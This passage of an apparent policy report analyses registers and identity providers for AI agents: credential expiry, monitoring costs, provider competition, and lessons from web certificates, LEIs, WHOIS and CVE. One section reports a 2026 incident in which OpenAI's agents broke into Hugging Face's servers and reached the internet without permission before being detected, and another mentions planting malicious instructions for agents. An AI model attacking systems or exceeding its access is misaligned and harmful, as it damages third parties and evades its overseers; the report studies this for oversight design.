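| 1 hour | 30 minutes | $5,000 | About 13,000 |

Because credentials are renewed early, the averages slightly understate how long a stolen credential stays valid. If renewal happens two-thirds of the way through a credential's life and thieves copy only keys still in use, a stolen 47-day credential has about 31 days left on average. The averages also hold only if the thief can't steal the replacement key in the same way.

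Short-lived credentials don't stop a dishonest operator if they renew automatically. The identity provider still has to decide not to renew them, and it has the same reasons to hesitate as it does over revoking them. But it only has to withhold the next credential, and this works without shops checking a revocation list.

The burden on operators depends mainly on automation. Akamai, which sells security services to website owners, estimates that moving from yearly to 47-day certificates multiplies the renewal work by nine and makes outages inevitable for companies that track renewals in spreadsheets. Davidson (2025), writing for the certificate issuer DigiCert in *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days*, also calls automation essential. Both companies profit if customers agree, but nobody could renew a one-hour credential by hand.

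An operator with 10,000 agents that renew one-hour credentials every 40 minutes would need 360,000 renewals a day. Each renewal takes little computing, so the bigger problem may be downtime. If the identity provider's servers failed, the first agents would lose their credentials after 20 minutes and the last after an hour. With 47-day credentials, the servers could be down for two weeks before any agent stopped. An operator might therefore want one-hour credentials for agents that make payments and longer ones for agents that only read web pages.

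### What monitoring is worth to an operator

None of these measures works until somebody notices the harm. Suppose the agent in the earlier example has a 5% chance each year of a fault that would run unnoticed for 100 hours, and monitoring would catch it at once. Each hour of the fault costs society $8,000, so monitoring is worth $40,000 a year to society. A registered operator saves $2,000 for each hour avoided, so monitoring is worth only $10,000 a year to it. Monitoring is worth nothing to an unregistered operator, which would keep the agent running even if it knew about the fault. If monitoring costs $25,000 a year, neither operator will buy it, although it is worth $15,000 more than that to society. Operators can also have a legal reason not to monitor, because alerts they leave unread can become evidence of negligence.

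There is little evidence on how many operators keep usable logs or even a full list of their agents. Staufer and colleagues found that ten of the 30 agents they studied provided detailed records of their actions and six gave summaries of their reasoning. Twelve offered no monitoring of usage, or only told users when they had reached a usage limit. For many business agents, public documents didn't make clear whether a customer could monitor individual runs. Operators' practices may also differ from what products offer, since an operator may have added its own logging or may never open the logs the product provides. Shared access keys, which Otsuka and colleagues found to be common, make logs less useful.

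### What OpenAI missed in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face shows that even a leading developer can fail to notice what its agents are doing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it linked the attack to its own agents.

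Hugging Face noticed the attack first. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that the company credited software that detects unusual behaviour on its systems. The company had more reason to look because its own servers were under attack.

OpenAI already had monitoring software that reads its models' reasoning, but hadn't applied it to these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, though it made this estimate after it knew what to look for. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had also seen agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the managers who handled a related security problem in July didn't understand how serious this was.

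Keeping records is also much cheaper than reading them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, drew on about 1,300 records of individual agents' runs for its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators estimate that they used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which they received free, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". Most small operators could not afford such an investigation, so they need alerts that pick out the few records worth reading.

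OpenAI has since required staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Uncertainty, the operator's usual excuse for waiting, now leads to a pause. If the activity causes $10,000 of harm an hour, it could cause $5,000 in those 30 minutes. But OpenAI wrote the rule and enforces it, so outsiders can't easily tell whether staff follow it when a pause would delay an important project.

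### Who sees the logs

Detailed logs also create risks. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked records of an agent's activity could help attackers choose valuable targets. If attackers know which websites an agent often visits, they can plant malicious instructions there. An identity provider that answers an online check every time an agent visits a shop could also build a record of a customer's shopping, much as certificate issuers could build a record of someone's web browsing.

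Different parties need different amounts of data. The operator needs the full log to find a fault. A shop needs a record of its own dealings with the agent, and the identity provider needs complaints and the credential's status. An investigator could ask the operator for more after an incident, if the operator had kept it.

*Agent Authenticator* proposes a scheme that would give operators a reason to preserve the records of their agents' actions. Each agent would maintain these records in a linked chain, and a break in the chain would revoke its credential, so an operator that deleted an embarrassing entry would lose the agent's access. Someone would still have to read the records to monitor the agent, since the chain can prove only that they are intact.

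## What happens when identity providers compete?

An identity provider that revokes too slowly may lose the trust of shops, but one that revokes readily may lose paying customers to a more lenient rival. Which risk matters more to a provider depends on what else it sells and how many rival providers shops accept.

### Who provides agent identity

Cloudflare and Akamai are content-delivery networks, which deliver websites' pages to visitors and filter traffic. Cloudflare keeps a public directory of the bots it recognises, and in August 2025 it added a class of "signed agents", which act for many different users and sign their requests. As Lee explains in *The age of agents*, an operator applies through a form and must comply with Cloudflare's policy. Cloudflare planned to let its enterprise customers set one rule for all signed agents. Akamai also checks signatures before a request reaches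 the website. The customer decides whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the agent, as Chokshi (2025) explains in *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication*.

Both companies earn their money from websites, but Cloudflare now serves agents too. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Issues AI Agents a Wallet and Identity* (2026) reports that agents running on Cloudflare's platform can get a "stable identity" and a wallet. Roberts (2026) writes in *Cloudflare just launched a permanent ID tool and wallet for AI shopping* that a merchant can use the service to confirm that an agent is acting for a particular customer.

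The card networks are building on the same signatures. In October 2025, Cloudflare (2025) announced that it was working with the largest payment companies on a way for shops to authenticate agents. Chokshi also mentions Skyfire, whose "Know Your Agent" credentials tie an agent to a verified organisation or user. The domain registrar GoDaddy is promoting its Agent Name Service as an open standard alongside Web Bot Auth, according to webhosting.today's *Cloudflare and GoDaddy make AI crawlers pay their way* (2026).

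| Provider | Examples | What it earns from the role | Who accepts its identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-delivery networks | Cloudflare, Akamai | Subscriptions from websites, and business from agents on their platforms | Websites they protect, if the owner agrees |
| Card networks | Visa, Mastercard | More card purchases, which bring fees | Shops that join their schemes |
| Cloud and workplace-identity firms | Amazon, Microsoft | Computing charges and licences | Mostly the customer's own systems, though Cloudflare and Akamai check Amazon's signatures |
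| Domain registrars | GoDaddy | Sales of names and hosting | Services that choose to look the name up |
| Blockchain projects | ERC-8004 | Network fees, which go to whoever runs the blockchain | Marketplaces and programs on that blockchain |
| States | Estonia (planned) | No profit | Probably public agencies first |

Most of these providers earn little from checking operators and offer agent identities to help sell other products. A registrar that wants to sell more names gains little by turning applicants away. A card network has more reason to be careful, because shops would leave a scheme that sent them fraudulent orders.

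### How competition can weaken checks

Suppose 1,000 honest operators and 100 fraudsters want credentials. A strict provider charges $200, takes a week and catches 95 of the fraudsters. A lenient one charges $20, takes a minute and catches 20. If shops treat the two credentials alike, everyone goes to the lenient provider, and fraudsters get 80 of the 1,080 credentials it issues.

Now suppose that a shop makes $10 on an honest order and loses $200 on a fraudulent one, and that everyone with a credential orders equally often. The shop would lose an average of $5.56 per order from agents with the lenient provider's credentials. If it accepted only the strict provider's, fraudsters would hold five of 1,005 credentials, and it would make $8.96 per order. Honest operators would then pay the extra $180 if access to such shops were worth more to them than the money and the week's delay. (All these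 figures are invented.)

The strict provider therefore survives only if shops can tell it from the lenient one. A large shop can count fraudulent orders by provider. A shop that gets 20 agent orders a year would expect one or two fraudulent ones from the lenient provider's customers, which is too few to judge by. A website that only shows pages may never notice the difference, because a fraudster reading its pages does it almost no harm.

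### The market for web certificates

Website owners choose and pay the company that issues their certificate, while visitors rely on its checks. Several researchers had claimed that this produced a race to the bottom among certificate issuers, and some blamed the race for poor security. Asghari, van Eeten and colleagues explain in *Security Economics in the HTTPS Value Chain* why this claim was plausible. Buyers can't see how well an issuer protects its systems. Browsers also accept a certificate for any web address from any issuer they trust, so even if Google pays more for a careful issuer, an attacker can still impersonate Google with a certificate from a careless one.

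The researchers tested the claim with about 1.5 million valid certificates, collected in a 2010 scan of the internet's public web servers, and with prices from February 2013. They found "no race to the bottom". Symantec, GoDaddy and Comodo together had more than three-quarters of the market, and expensive brands sold well. Prices ranged from $0 to $249 for the simplest certificates and from $100 to $1,520 for those with the most thorough check. RapidSSL, Symantec's cheap brand, had less than 0.5% of the market for the simplest certificates.

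Asghari and colleagues explain this partly with what they call anecdotal evidence, from conversations with large companies that bought certificates. One manager had thousands of web addresses belonging to dozens of legal entities and valued help with billing and reporting. A well-known brand also protected the buyer from blame if something went wrong. These benefits mattered much more to buyers than a few hundred dollars. Buyers were willing to pay for security, but they got a reputation for it, which they could not check.

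The study measured prices, but an issuer can charge a lot for a careless check. About half of the certificates were the simplest kind, which might only require the owner to answer an email. The data also predate Let's Encrypt, which made such certificates free. In 2019, Chrome and Firefox stopped showing a company's verified name beside the web address, so websites lost the most visible reward for a thorough check. Agent operators will probably also settle for the lightest check that gets them full access, even if competition never drives prices down.

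### How browser makers disciplined issuers

DigiNotar was a small Dutch issuer that supplied certificates to much of the country's government. In July 2011, an intruder broke into its systems and created 531 false certificates for addresses belonging to Google, Facebook, the CIA and others. Investigators found that DigiNotar had skipped 30 critical software updates, ran no antivirus software and protected all its systems with a single, very weak password. It had still passed regular audits by well-known accounting firms. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, wrote that the attack had compromised the communications of "millions of citizens", and some experts feared for the lives of Iranian activists.

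Browser makers revoked their trust in all DigiNotar certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks. Its customers had about a week to find and replace tens of thousands of certificates, and Dutch officials feared a blackout of government services.

Attackers had also broken into Comodo, GlobalSign and Verisign, but browsers kept trusting them. Dropping a large issuer would have cut users off from much of the encrypted web, and ENISA suggested that such issuers might be too large to fail. Size may not be the only reason browsers treated DigiNotar differently, because the damage there was severe. Asghari and colleagues found that being too large to drop attracted buyers, because a large issuer's customers were less likely to need new certificates in a hurry. Security failures across the industry could therefore send more business to the biggest issuers, including those whose own security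 had failed.

Browser makers later showed that they could remove a large issuer if they did it slowly. In 2015, Google discovered that Symantec staff had issued certificates for Google's addresses without permission. In March 2017, Chrome's developers accused Symantec of failing to supervise the issuing of at least 30,000 certificates, a number Symantec disputed. Because Symantec was so large, Chrome withdrew its trust in stages and finished 19 months later, in October 2018. Symantec still had to leave the market, and by then it had sold the business to DigiCert, which issued replacement certificates.

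In 2024, Google and Mozilla decided that their browsers would reject new certificates from Entrust, an established issuer that had repeatedly broken the industry's rules and failed to deliver promised improvements. The browsers still accepted certificates issued before a set date until they expired, so customers could switch issuers at their next renewal and no website had to go offline. Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo the following year.

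A browser can remove an issuer this way faster when certificates are short-lived. With a 47-day limit, a rejected issuer's last certificate expires within seven weeks. If agents used one-hour credentials, shops could be rid of a bad provider in an hour, but every honest operator using that provider would need another within the same hour. Shops would have to give notice, or operators would need a second provider ready. After the breaches of 2011, some companies began using certificates from two suppliers.

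### When shops accept only a few providers

Large identity providers have an advantage that certificate issuers lacked. Identifying agents that don't announce themselves requires examples of how agents behave, and *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) suggests that companies that see a lot of web traffic may be better at it. A company that recognises agents well attracts more websites, which give it more traffic to learn from.

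Cloudflare and Akamai are already far ahead, since they handle traffic for about half of the popular sites that Chen and colleagues studied. A partnership with GoDaddy lets owners of GoDaddy-hosted websites use Cloudflare's controls without becoming Cloudflare customers. Sites that use Cloudflare send AI crawlers more than a billion "payment required" replies a day, according to webhosting.today.

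A provider in this position could charge for access as well as for its checks. In the earlier base case, an operator gained $10,000 a year if every service rewarded identified agents. If one provider decided which agents half of those services recognised, the operator would pay that provider up to $5,000 a year, minus the operator's other costs, even if the check cost $20. The provider could also impose conditions, such as use of its wallet.

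A provider might also favour its own agents. Amazon sells a platform for running agents, has its own shopping assistant and has tried to keep Perplexity's agent out of its shop. Cloudflare sells Browser Rendering, a browser on its servers that agents can control, and included it in the signed-agent class from the start. But Cloudflare also gave the product the bot score it uses for obvious automation, so websites could still recognise and block it. The first outsiders it admitted included Browserbase and Anchor Browser, which sell similar browsers. A company trying to shut out competitors wouldn't do this, although Cloudflare may have less reason to accommodate them once its programme is established.

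### The dispute over Cloudflare's programme

The programme drew criticism soon after it started. positiveblue calls it "a wolf in sheep's clothing" in *Cloudflare's Signed Agents System Criticized as Internet Gatekeeping*, mainly objecting that people who build for the web should not need one company's permission. positiveblue argues that anyone can use a protocol, whereas Cloudflare has created a list of approved suppliers. The journalist Mathew Ingram raises a similar concern in *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, describing the plan as an index of agents that Cloudflare approves as trusted.

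Agent Community objects specifically to Cloudflare's traffic requirement. Besides meeting the policy, an agent has to produce a minimum volume of traffic, and Cloudflare removes it from the list if its traffic stops. This is harmless to OpenAI, but a hobbyist's agent may never reach the threshold, especially if sites turn it away because it isn't listed. Agent Community accepts that the programme is useful quality control for Cloudflare's paying customers, but argues that it is gatekeeping for everyone else.

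Cloudflare's defence is that it controls only one list among many. Its *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposes that a register of agents be a simple text file of the web addresses where agents publish their keys. Anyone can write such a list, and a website can import several. Cloudflare expects website owners to choose lists compiled by others and to take their settings with them if they switch content-delivery networks. The signatures follow an open standard, and Akamai, a competitor, also checks them. Cloudflare can add that each website's owner decides whom to admit and that many owners asked for better controls. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half of the traffic reaching its customers' sites is now automated.

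Both sides have a point, because anyone can sign requests but Cloudflare decides which agents enter its directory. Whether that makes Cloudflare a gatekeeper depends on what happens to agents outside the directory. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the only agent that Cloudflare's free tools fully blocked was in the directory, so approval was neither necessary nor sufficient for access. But the test covered only one website, and website owners may come to rely on the directory as agent traffic grows.

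Rival lists also matter only if Cloudflare's customers can use them easily. In October 2025, the software for importing lists was a demonstration that website owners had to run on their own servers, and Cloudflare was still working to add this feature to its main products. The charge that Cloudflare is a gatekeeper would be much weaker if customers could pick another organisation's list as easily as Cloudflare's, but the open format will make little difference if most of them keep whatever setting Cloudflare chooses.

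In November 2026, Cloudflare announced Trusted Agent Delegation, a coalition that is to take proposals on agent identity to standards bodies. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, notes that Cloudflare has not named the coalition's members, so it is impossible to tell whether small operators have a say. Rijo also describes a new control that should please operators. A website can now use a scrambled user ID to act against one abusive account behind a shared agent and keep serving the agent's other customers.

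### Who could discipline agents' identity providers?

Browser makers could discipline certificate issuers because nearly every website visitor used one of a few browsers, and because issuers weren't their customers. No company has the same position with agents. An agent can contact a shop without using Chrome or Safari, so removing an identity provider from a browser's list might have no effect.

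Content-delivery networks come closest to being able to discipline careless identity providers. If Cloudflare and Akamai stopped recognising a provider, its credentials would immediately lose much of their value. But Cloudflare also issues identities, so it would be judging its competitors. Google has a similar conflict, since it issues web certificates and also decides which other issuers Chrome trusts, yet Chrome's sanctions against Symantec and Entrust still made the web safer. Those sanctions were credible partly because Google published its evidence and other browser makers reached their own decisions. Cloudflare and Akamai could also publish their evidence and decide independently of each other.

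Card networks could refuse payments from agents whose credentials come from a bad identity provider. They have a strong reason to, but they have no influence over agents that only read pages or send messages. A large retailer could also refuse these agents, but Amazon's dispute with Perplexity suggests that rivals would question its motives.

These companies might also act together. *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare's AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* (Montti, 2026) reports that Google, Shopify and several browser makers have backed PACT, a protocol that Cloudflare proposed for establishing trust in agents. Such a group could agree on minimum checks and a procedure for removing providers that don't perform them. It would need members that don't sell identities, such as shops and consumer groups, or big providers could use it to keep small ones out. Governments could also withdraw recognition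 from a bad provider, and the draft AI AGENT Act in the US Senate has provisions on certification bodies.

### What common standards can fix

If every provider used its own format, a shop would support only the two or three biggest. A common format makes it cheap to accept a small provider as well. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less duplication between the two main web standards bodies than one might expect, although at least half a dozen other organisations are working on AI standards too. At the IETF's meeting in San Francisco, at least three separate groups discussed identifying agents or tracing who had delegated what to them, as Flanagan (2026) describes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*

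Even with a common standard, however, someone still has to decide which providers to trust. Every web certificate follows the same format, but an issuer still needs each browser maker's approval before its certificates work in that browser. Common standards would make it easier for shops to replace a dominant provider, but wouldn't give them a reason to. The standards could also make lax checks more attractive, because a careless provider's credentials would work in the same software as everyone else's.

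### Public logs and independent audits

Providers have good reason to hide their failures. Attackers broke into Verisign in 2010, but the public learned of it only in 2012, when Reuters found it mentioned in a filing to the US financial regulator. CircleID's *A Look at the Security Collapse in the HTTPS Market* (2014) cites a report that lists concealed incidents and damage borne by users among the market's basic problems.

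Certificate Transparency, which Google developed after the DigiNotar attack, makes it hard for issuers to hide certificates that they issued without the web address owner's request. Issuers enter their certificates in public logs that nobody can alter without detection, and since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that aren't logged. The owner of a web address can search the logs for certificates it never requested. Google used the logs to find unrequested certificates that Symantec had issued for Google's addresses in 2015.

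A similar log for agents would let a price-comparison firm discover that a provider had issued a credential in its name to somebody else. If the log recorded suspensions, researchers could also see which providers' customers caused the most complaints. But a public entry for each agent would reveal much about an operator's business, and an operator with 10,000 agents that each get a new credential every 40 minutes would add 360,000 entries a day. Logging only each operator's main credential would be enough, and the short-lived ones could stay private. The log also wouldn't show whether the provider had checked the operator properly, because a fraudster's entry would look the same as any other.

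An audit can examine the checks themselves, but DigiNotar's clean audits suggest that this may reveal little. Issuers usually choose and pay their auditors, who may lose a client by reporting problems. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative in Gujarat, India, by assigning pollution auditors to factories at random, paying them from a common pool and rechecking some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. An agent register could collect an audit fee from every provider and choose the auditors itself. It could also send each provider false applications, which would test the provider's checks more directly than reading its account of them.

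### Taking an identity to another provider

An operator that can't leave its provider has to accept the provider's terms. Under Web Bot Auth, an agent's identifier is a web address, so an operator that owns the address can keep using it after changing hosting companies. But the operator can't transfer its listing in Cloudflare's directory to Akamai, and one marketplace may not recognize a good record from another.

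Portability also lets operators escape discipline, since they could move an agent that is about to be suspended to a more lenient provider. The new provider therefore has to receive the agent's open complaints and suspensions along with its identifier, and should refuse to restore a suspended agent without reviewing the case. The old provider should not be able to block the move, because it could then invent complaints to keep good customers from leaving.

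Drake proposes a way for an agent to change registrars and keep its identifier. The new registrar sends a random number, and the agent signs it with the security chip or token already linked to its identity in the registry. The registry then records the new registrar. The April version doesn't require the old registrar's consent. The draft calls for a signature from an enrolled device, so it is less clear how an agent with no security hardware would move.

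### Separating policy, register and retail

Drake's draft separates registries and their competing registrars from a governing authority. Each registry would cover one or more namespaces, which are groups of identities with a common prefix. The authority, like ICANN, would set the rules, accredit registries and registrars, and settle disputes. It would include technology companies, civil society and academics, with government observers, so that no single company controlled it.

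If the authority set the minimum check, registrars would compete on price and service and have less room to compete by offering lax checks. Before enrolling an agent, a registrar would have to search the registry to see whether the agent's security chip already supported another identity. If one registrar rejected a fraudster for reusing a chip, the next would too. Both rules would still depend on registrars following them honestly.

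The authority would also publish a list of chip makers from which registrars may accept hardware, with public criteria modelled on those that Mozilla and Chrome use for certificate issuers. This would give the authority a role over chip makers and registrars like the one browser makers have over certificate issuers.

The draft also bars a registrar that suspects fraud from permanently closing an identity, since only the authority's dispute process can decide that. This protects an operator whose registrar wants to favour another customer, but it could leave a fraudulent identity open for weeks. Drake describes the register as "a birth certificate office, not a police department" and leaves shops and reputation services to judge conduct. Each shop would have to find out for itself that an agent had become dangerous, or pay someone to tell it.

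Drake's structure would still leave each namespace's registry with a monopoly, because detecting duplicate chips requires a single master record. Operators could change registrars but not the registry, so the authority would have to control the registry's terms, as ICANN does through its contract with Verisign for .com names.

The draft also lets any organisation with a domain name run its own namespace as both registry and registrar, an exception that could undo much of the separation. An operator that leaves such a namespace gets a new identifier. The old record would link to the new one, but Drake advises reputation services to discount a record that moves this way. A large platform could therefore enrol agents in its own namespace and deter their operators from leaving. Drake's company, 1id.com, uses a namespace of this kind.

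ICANN's rules matter because almost everyone already uses the domain name system. Drake's authority would start with nothing that shops or operators need, so it would probably depend on Cloudflare, Akamai and the card networks to accept its identities. These companies might welcome a shared register that spared them the cost of checking operators, but they would give up some control over which agents their customers recognise.

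## What keeps a register accurate and funded over the years?

A register entry can become wrong even if the identity provider checked the operator carefully, because the facts change later. The price-comparison firm may move its shopping agent to a newer model, replace the signing key or let the agent read customers' email. It may copy the agent and forget about some of the copies. It may also sell the business, or go bankrupt while its agents keep running on prepaid servers.

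Suppose 3% of the correct entries go out of date each month (an invented rate) and nobody fixes them. The share still correct after *n* months is 0.97 to the power *n*, which is 69% after one year and 48% after two. Some of these errors matter more than others. An old model name misleads a shop about which tests the agent has passed, but a dead complaints address leaves a cheated customer with nobody to write to.

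### Who would correct an entry?

The operator is usually the first to know that something has changed, but it already has its credential and gains little from updating the entry. In the earlier example, recognition by shops brought the shopping agent's operator $300 a year in extra business. Suppose a correction costs $50 in staff time, and the operator would lose the whole $300 if shops noticed the error. It will then make the correction only if it thinks the chance of shops noticing is more than one in six.

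Some errors save the operator money. In the liability example, being traceable cost the operator $600 a year. A broken complaints address might save it up to that amount, so even a certain loss of $300 in business wouldn't persuade it to repair the address.

Shops find errors in a register when a complaint sent to a listed contact bounces, but reporting the error mostly helps other shops. An organization that runs a register and earns a fee for every entry has little reason to look for entries that are out of date.

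### The Legal Entity Identifier

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for companies, funds and other organisations, used mainly in financial markets. *Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (FSB, 2024) traces the code to 2012, when G20 leaders asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators, for a way to identify the parties to financial contracts. Competing issuers check applicants and maintain their records, and GLEIF, a Swiss foundation, supervises the issuers.

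Each holder of a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) must confirm its details and pay a renewal fee every year. If it doesn't, the issuer marks the record as lapsed, but anyone can still look it up. GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) counted 3.1 million active LEIs at the end of June 2026, of which 62% were in good standing. The other 1.18 million belonged to organisations that, as far as anyone knew, still existed but hadn't renewed. The lapsed share was about 26% around 2019, according to A-Team Insight, and about 42% in 2024, according to the FSB's figures.

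A lapsed record may still be correct, but the FSB warns that nobody can be certain it is. A-Team Insight lists the problems that worried regulators, including misrepresented mergers and duplicate codes for the same organisation.

Other quality measures can hide the problem. GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026) gave the records an average score of 99.99 for February, when nearly four in ten had lapsed. Evidently, a record can pass GLEIF's checks even if no one has recently confirmed that it is true.

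Cost alone doesn't explain why LEIs lapse. KDPW, a Polish issuer, charges 261 złoty a year to issue or renew an LEI, or 211 a year if the holder pays for five years at once. GS1 (2026) sells five renewals for €180 or €275, depending on the country. These are small sums for a company that trades derivatives, though perhaps not for a small firm that needed an LEI for a single transaction.

GLEIF has a strong financial reason to want renewals. GLEIF's *Payments* (2025) generally requires issuers to pay it $11 a year for each current LEI and nothing for a lapsed one. If every lapsed holder renewed at that rate, GLEIF would collect up to $13 million more a year. Its *Annual Report 2025* records $18.6 million in fees and a loss of $0.4 million, compared with a loss of $1.1 million in 2024. GLEIF had $10.3 million in cash, enough to cover a little over half a year's running costs.

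When a holder renews a lapsed LEI, the issuer also owes GLEIF for the missed quarters, up to $33, so skipping a few years doesn't save the issuer much. This is fair to holders that renewed on time, but it makes bringing an old record up to date slightly more expensive.

### Where renewal is required

Financial rules often require a current legal entity identifier (LEI) from one party to a trade but accept a lapsed one from the other. The first three rows of the table draw on Perrott (2025), *LEI Status Requirements*, and the last draws on the text of the American rule, *Legal entity identifiers*, in the eCFR.

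| Use | Who needs a current LEI | Who can let it lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of new derivatives trades, UK | The party that reports | The other party |
| Reports of trades in shares and bonds, under the MiFIR rules | The firm that carries out the trade | The buyer and seller |
| Reports of new securities loans, under the SFTR rules | The party that reports | The other party |
| Swaps, US | Dealers, major participants, trading venues, clearing houses and data repositories | Others must "maintain" an LEI, but the explicit duty to renew doesn't name them |

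A company that appears only as another firm's customer therefore needs an LEI to start trading but can often keep trading after the LEI lapses. A-Team Insight blamed this difference for many of the lapses around 2019.

Renewal rates vary widely between countries. In the second quarter of 2026, holders renewed 89.8% of LEIs in Japan, 78.5% in India and 74.4% in Germany, compared with 57.1% worldwide. In China, holders did not renew 97.8% of LEIs. The FSB reports that China made LEI adoption mandatory under a 2020 strategy, and that this drove rapid growth in Asia. The mandate evidently got companies to register but not to renew.

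India ties the LEI to credit, which companies need repeatedly. The Reserve Bank of India bars lenders from granting, renewing or increasing credit for covered borrowers that have not obtained an LEI. The rule refers only to obtaining a code, but Mondaq lists periodic renewal among borrowers' duties, and a company that returns to its bank each year is regularly reminded to renew. LEI Worldwide, which sells LEIs, calculated that only 15% of Indian LEIs had lapsed by April 2026, against 60% in the United States and 55% in Britain, and attributes India's low rate to the link with banking.

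The Indian figure makes renewal look slightly better than it is. Kech (2026), GLEIF's chief executive, reports that the number of Indian LEIs grew by 49.2% in 2025, and most of the new ones hadn't yet come up for renewal. The renewal rate of 78.5% is better evidence, and it is still high. LEI Worldwide also suggests that American and British holders renew less because sellers there compete for new customers and neglect old ones. That fits poorly with GLEIF's finding that the United States is among the least competitive markets, although many competing resellers could be selling LEIs from one large issuer.

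Since April 2024, each LEI has also carried a public mark showing whether its holder renewed on time and disclosed its parent companies. The share of LEIs in good standing has risen from about 58% to 62% since autumn 2024, but some of the rise comes from growth in the number of Indian LEIs. The mark probably motivates holders less than the risk of being refused a loan.

An agent register could end up with the Japanese or the Chinese result, depending on whether shops keep accepting lapsed entries. If they do, operators will register once and then neglect their entries.

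### Contact details for domain names

For years, the domain name system relied on reminders to keep owners' contact details accurate. Registrars had to email each owner once a year to ask for corrections, but an owner who ignored the email usually kept the domain.

In 2005, the US Government Accountability Office estimated that about 5% of .com, .net and .org domain names had plainly false contact details, such as a telephone number of all nines. It reported 45 bad entries through ICANN's complaints system. A month later, owners had corrected 11, and 33 were still wrong.

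NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, did a stricter study for ICANN in 2009, in which it tried to reach a sample of domain owners. Only 23% of the records were fully accurate, meaning that the postal address worked and belonged to the named owner, and the owner confirmed the details. About 46% passed a slightly looser test.

ICANN's own later checks tested whether a message could arrive, not whether it reached the right person, so their much better results don't show that accuracy had improved since 2009. By 2018, roughly nine in ten email addresses and nearly all postal addresses worked, but only about six in ten telephone numbers did. When the EU's data protection law took effect that year, registrars hid most owners' details and ICANN suspended the checks. Hiding the details protects owners from spam and harassment, but it also stops outsiders from spotting and reporting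 errors.

From 2014, registrars operating under ICANN's new, stricter contract had to suspend a domain name if its owner didn't answer a verification message within 15 days. Registrars reported suspending more than 800,000 names by the middle of that year. Some of the owners were surely honest people who took the message for a scam. An agent register that suspends operators for not replying should try several contacts first, and restore the entry as soon as someone answers.

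### One payer for the CVE list

Someone also has to pay for this checking. The CVE list gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that a software maker, a security firm and a hospital can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit, has run the list since 1999 with money from the US government. Hundreds of companies and agencies around the world assign the numbers, but one government contract pays for the central list.

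On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the CVE board that its contract to run the programme would expire the next day. The security firm VulnCheck reserved 1,000 CVE numbers in case the supply stopped. The US cybersecurity agency CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment. Some board members announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to reduce the programme's dependence on a single sponsor. The EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database the following month.

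The old entries would have survived, since MITRE had copies on a public website. But the assignment of new numbers and the correction of old entries would have stopped, so the list would have gradually become less complete and accurate. Rival lists could have filled the gap, but each might have given the same flaw a different number, defeating CVE's main purpose of giving each flaw a common number.

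The hypothetical register, which costs $5 million a year, would face the same danger if one government or one technology company paid for it. Fees from 50,000 operators are less likely to disappear all at once. But GLEIF's accounts show that fees don't guarantee a surplus, so the register would also need a reserve. Charging each operator an extra $10 a year would take ten years to build a reserve equal to one year's costs. A founding grant could supply the reserve sooner, and several sponsors with contracts ending in different years would be safer than one.

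### Expiry, renewal and checks

If entries expire unless operators renew them, abandoned entries eventually show up as expired. The next table uses the same 3% monthly decay rate and assumes that each renewal corrects every error.

| Illustrative arrangement | Entries that are right, on average |
|---|---|
| Every operator renews once a year | 84% |
| Every operator renews once a quarter | 96% |
| Yearly renewal, but operators skip four renewals in ten | 70% |
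| The same, counting only entries renewed on time | 84% |

Expiry helps a shop even when many operators don't renew, as long as the shop refuses lapsed entries. The shop then relies only on those in the last row.

Renewal is unlikely to correct every error in a register. Software can renew a credential automatically, as it does for web certificates, but this proves only that somebody's server still holds the key. A bankrupt firm's agent could keep renewing its credential until the hosting company switches off the server. The registrar should use software to check the key and perhaps the model in use, but ask a person about ownership and complaints. The registrar could send that person a test complaint, since a sensible reply would be harder to automate than ticking a box.

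Businesses that already know the operator could do some of the checking. Under the LEI system's validation agent model, a bank obtains LEIs for its clients using checks it made when it took them on. GLEIF charges between 50 cents and $5 a year for these LEIs, depending on volume, instead of $11. A cloud platform that bills an operator every month would notice when the operator stopped paying or changed its name.

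The register can also focus its checks on the agents people use most. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it has 50,000 entries and each check costs $20. Checking all of them yearly costs $1 million and keeps 84% of entries correct. If the busiest 10,000 agents make 95% of all transactions, checking those every quarter costs $800,000. Even if nobody had checked the rest for two years, about 93% of transactions would involve a correct entry. A rarely used agent would need a new check before its first large payment, since a thief might otherwise look for neglected identities to take over.

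Users' reports can also trigger checks. Anyone who finds a mistake in an LEI record can challenge it, and issuers took an average of four days to close a challenge in February 2026. That is far better than the response to the American investigators' domain complaints, most of which had achieved nothing after a month. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and a wrong complaints address may go unnoticed until the first victim needs it.

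### When an operator sells its agent

A sale can put a stranger in charge of an agent that shops trust. In the earlier example, a newcomer went 30 days without customers, which cost it $3,000. An operator leaving the market could sell its agent's good record for up to that amount, and thieves would also want to buy it.

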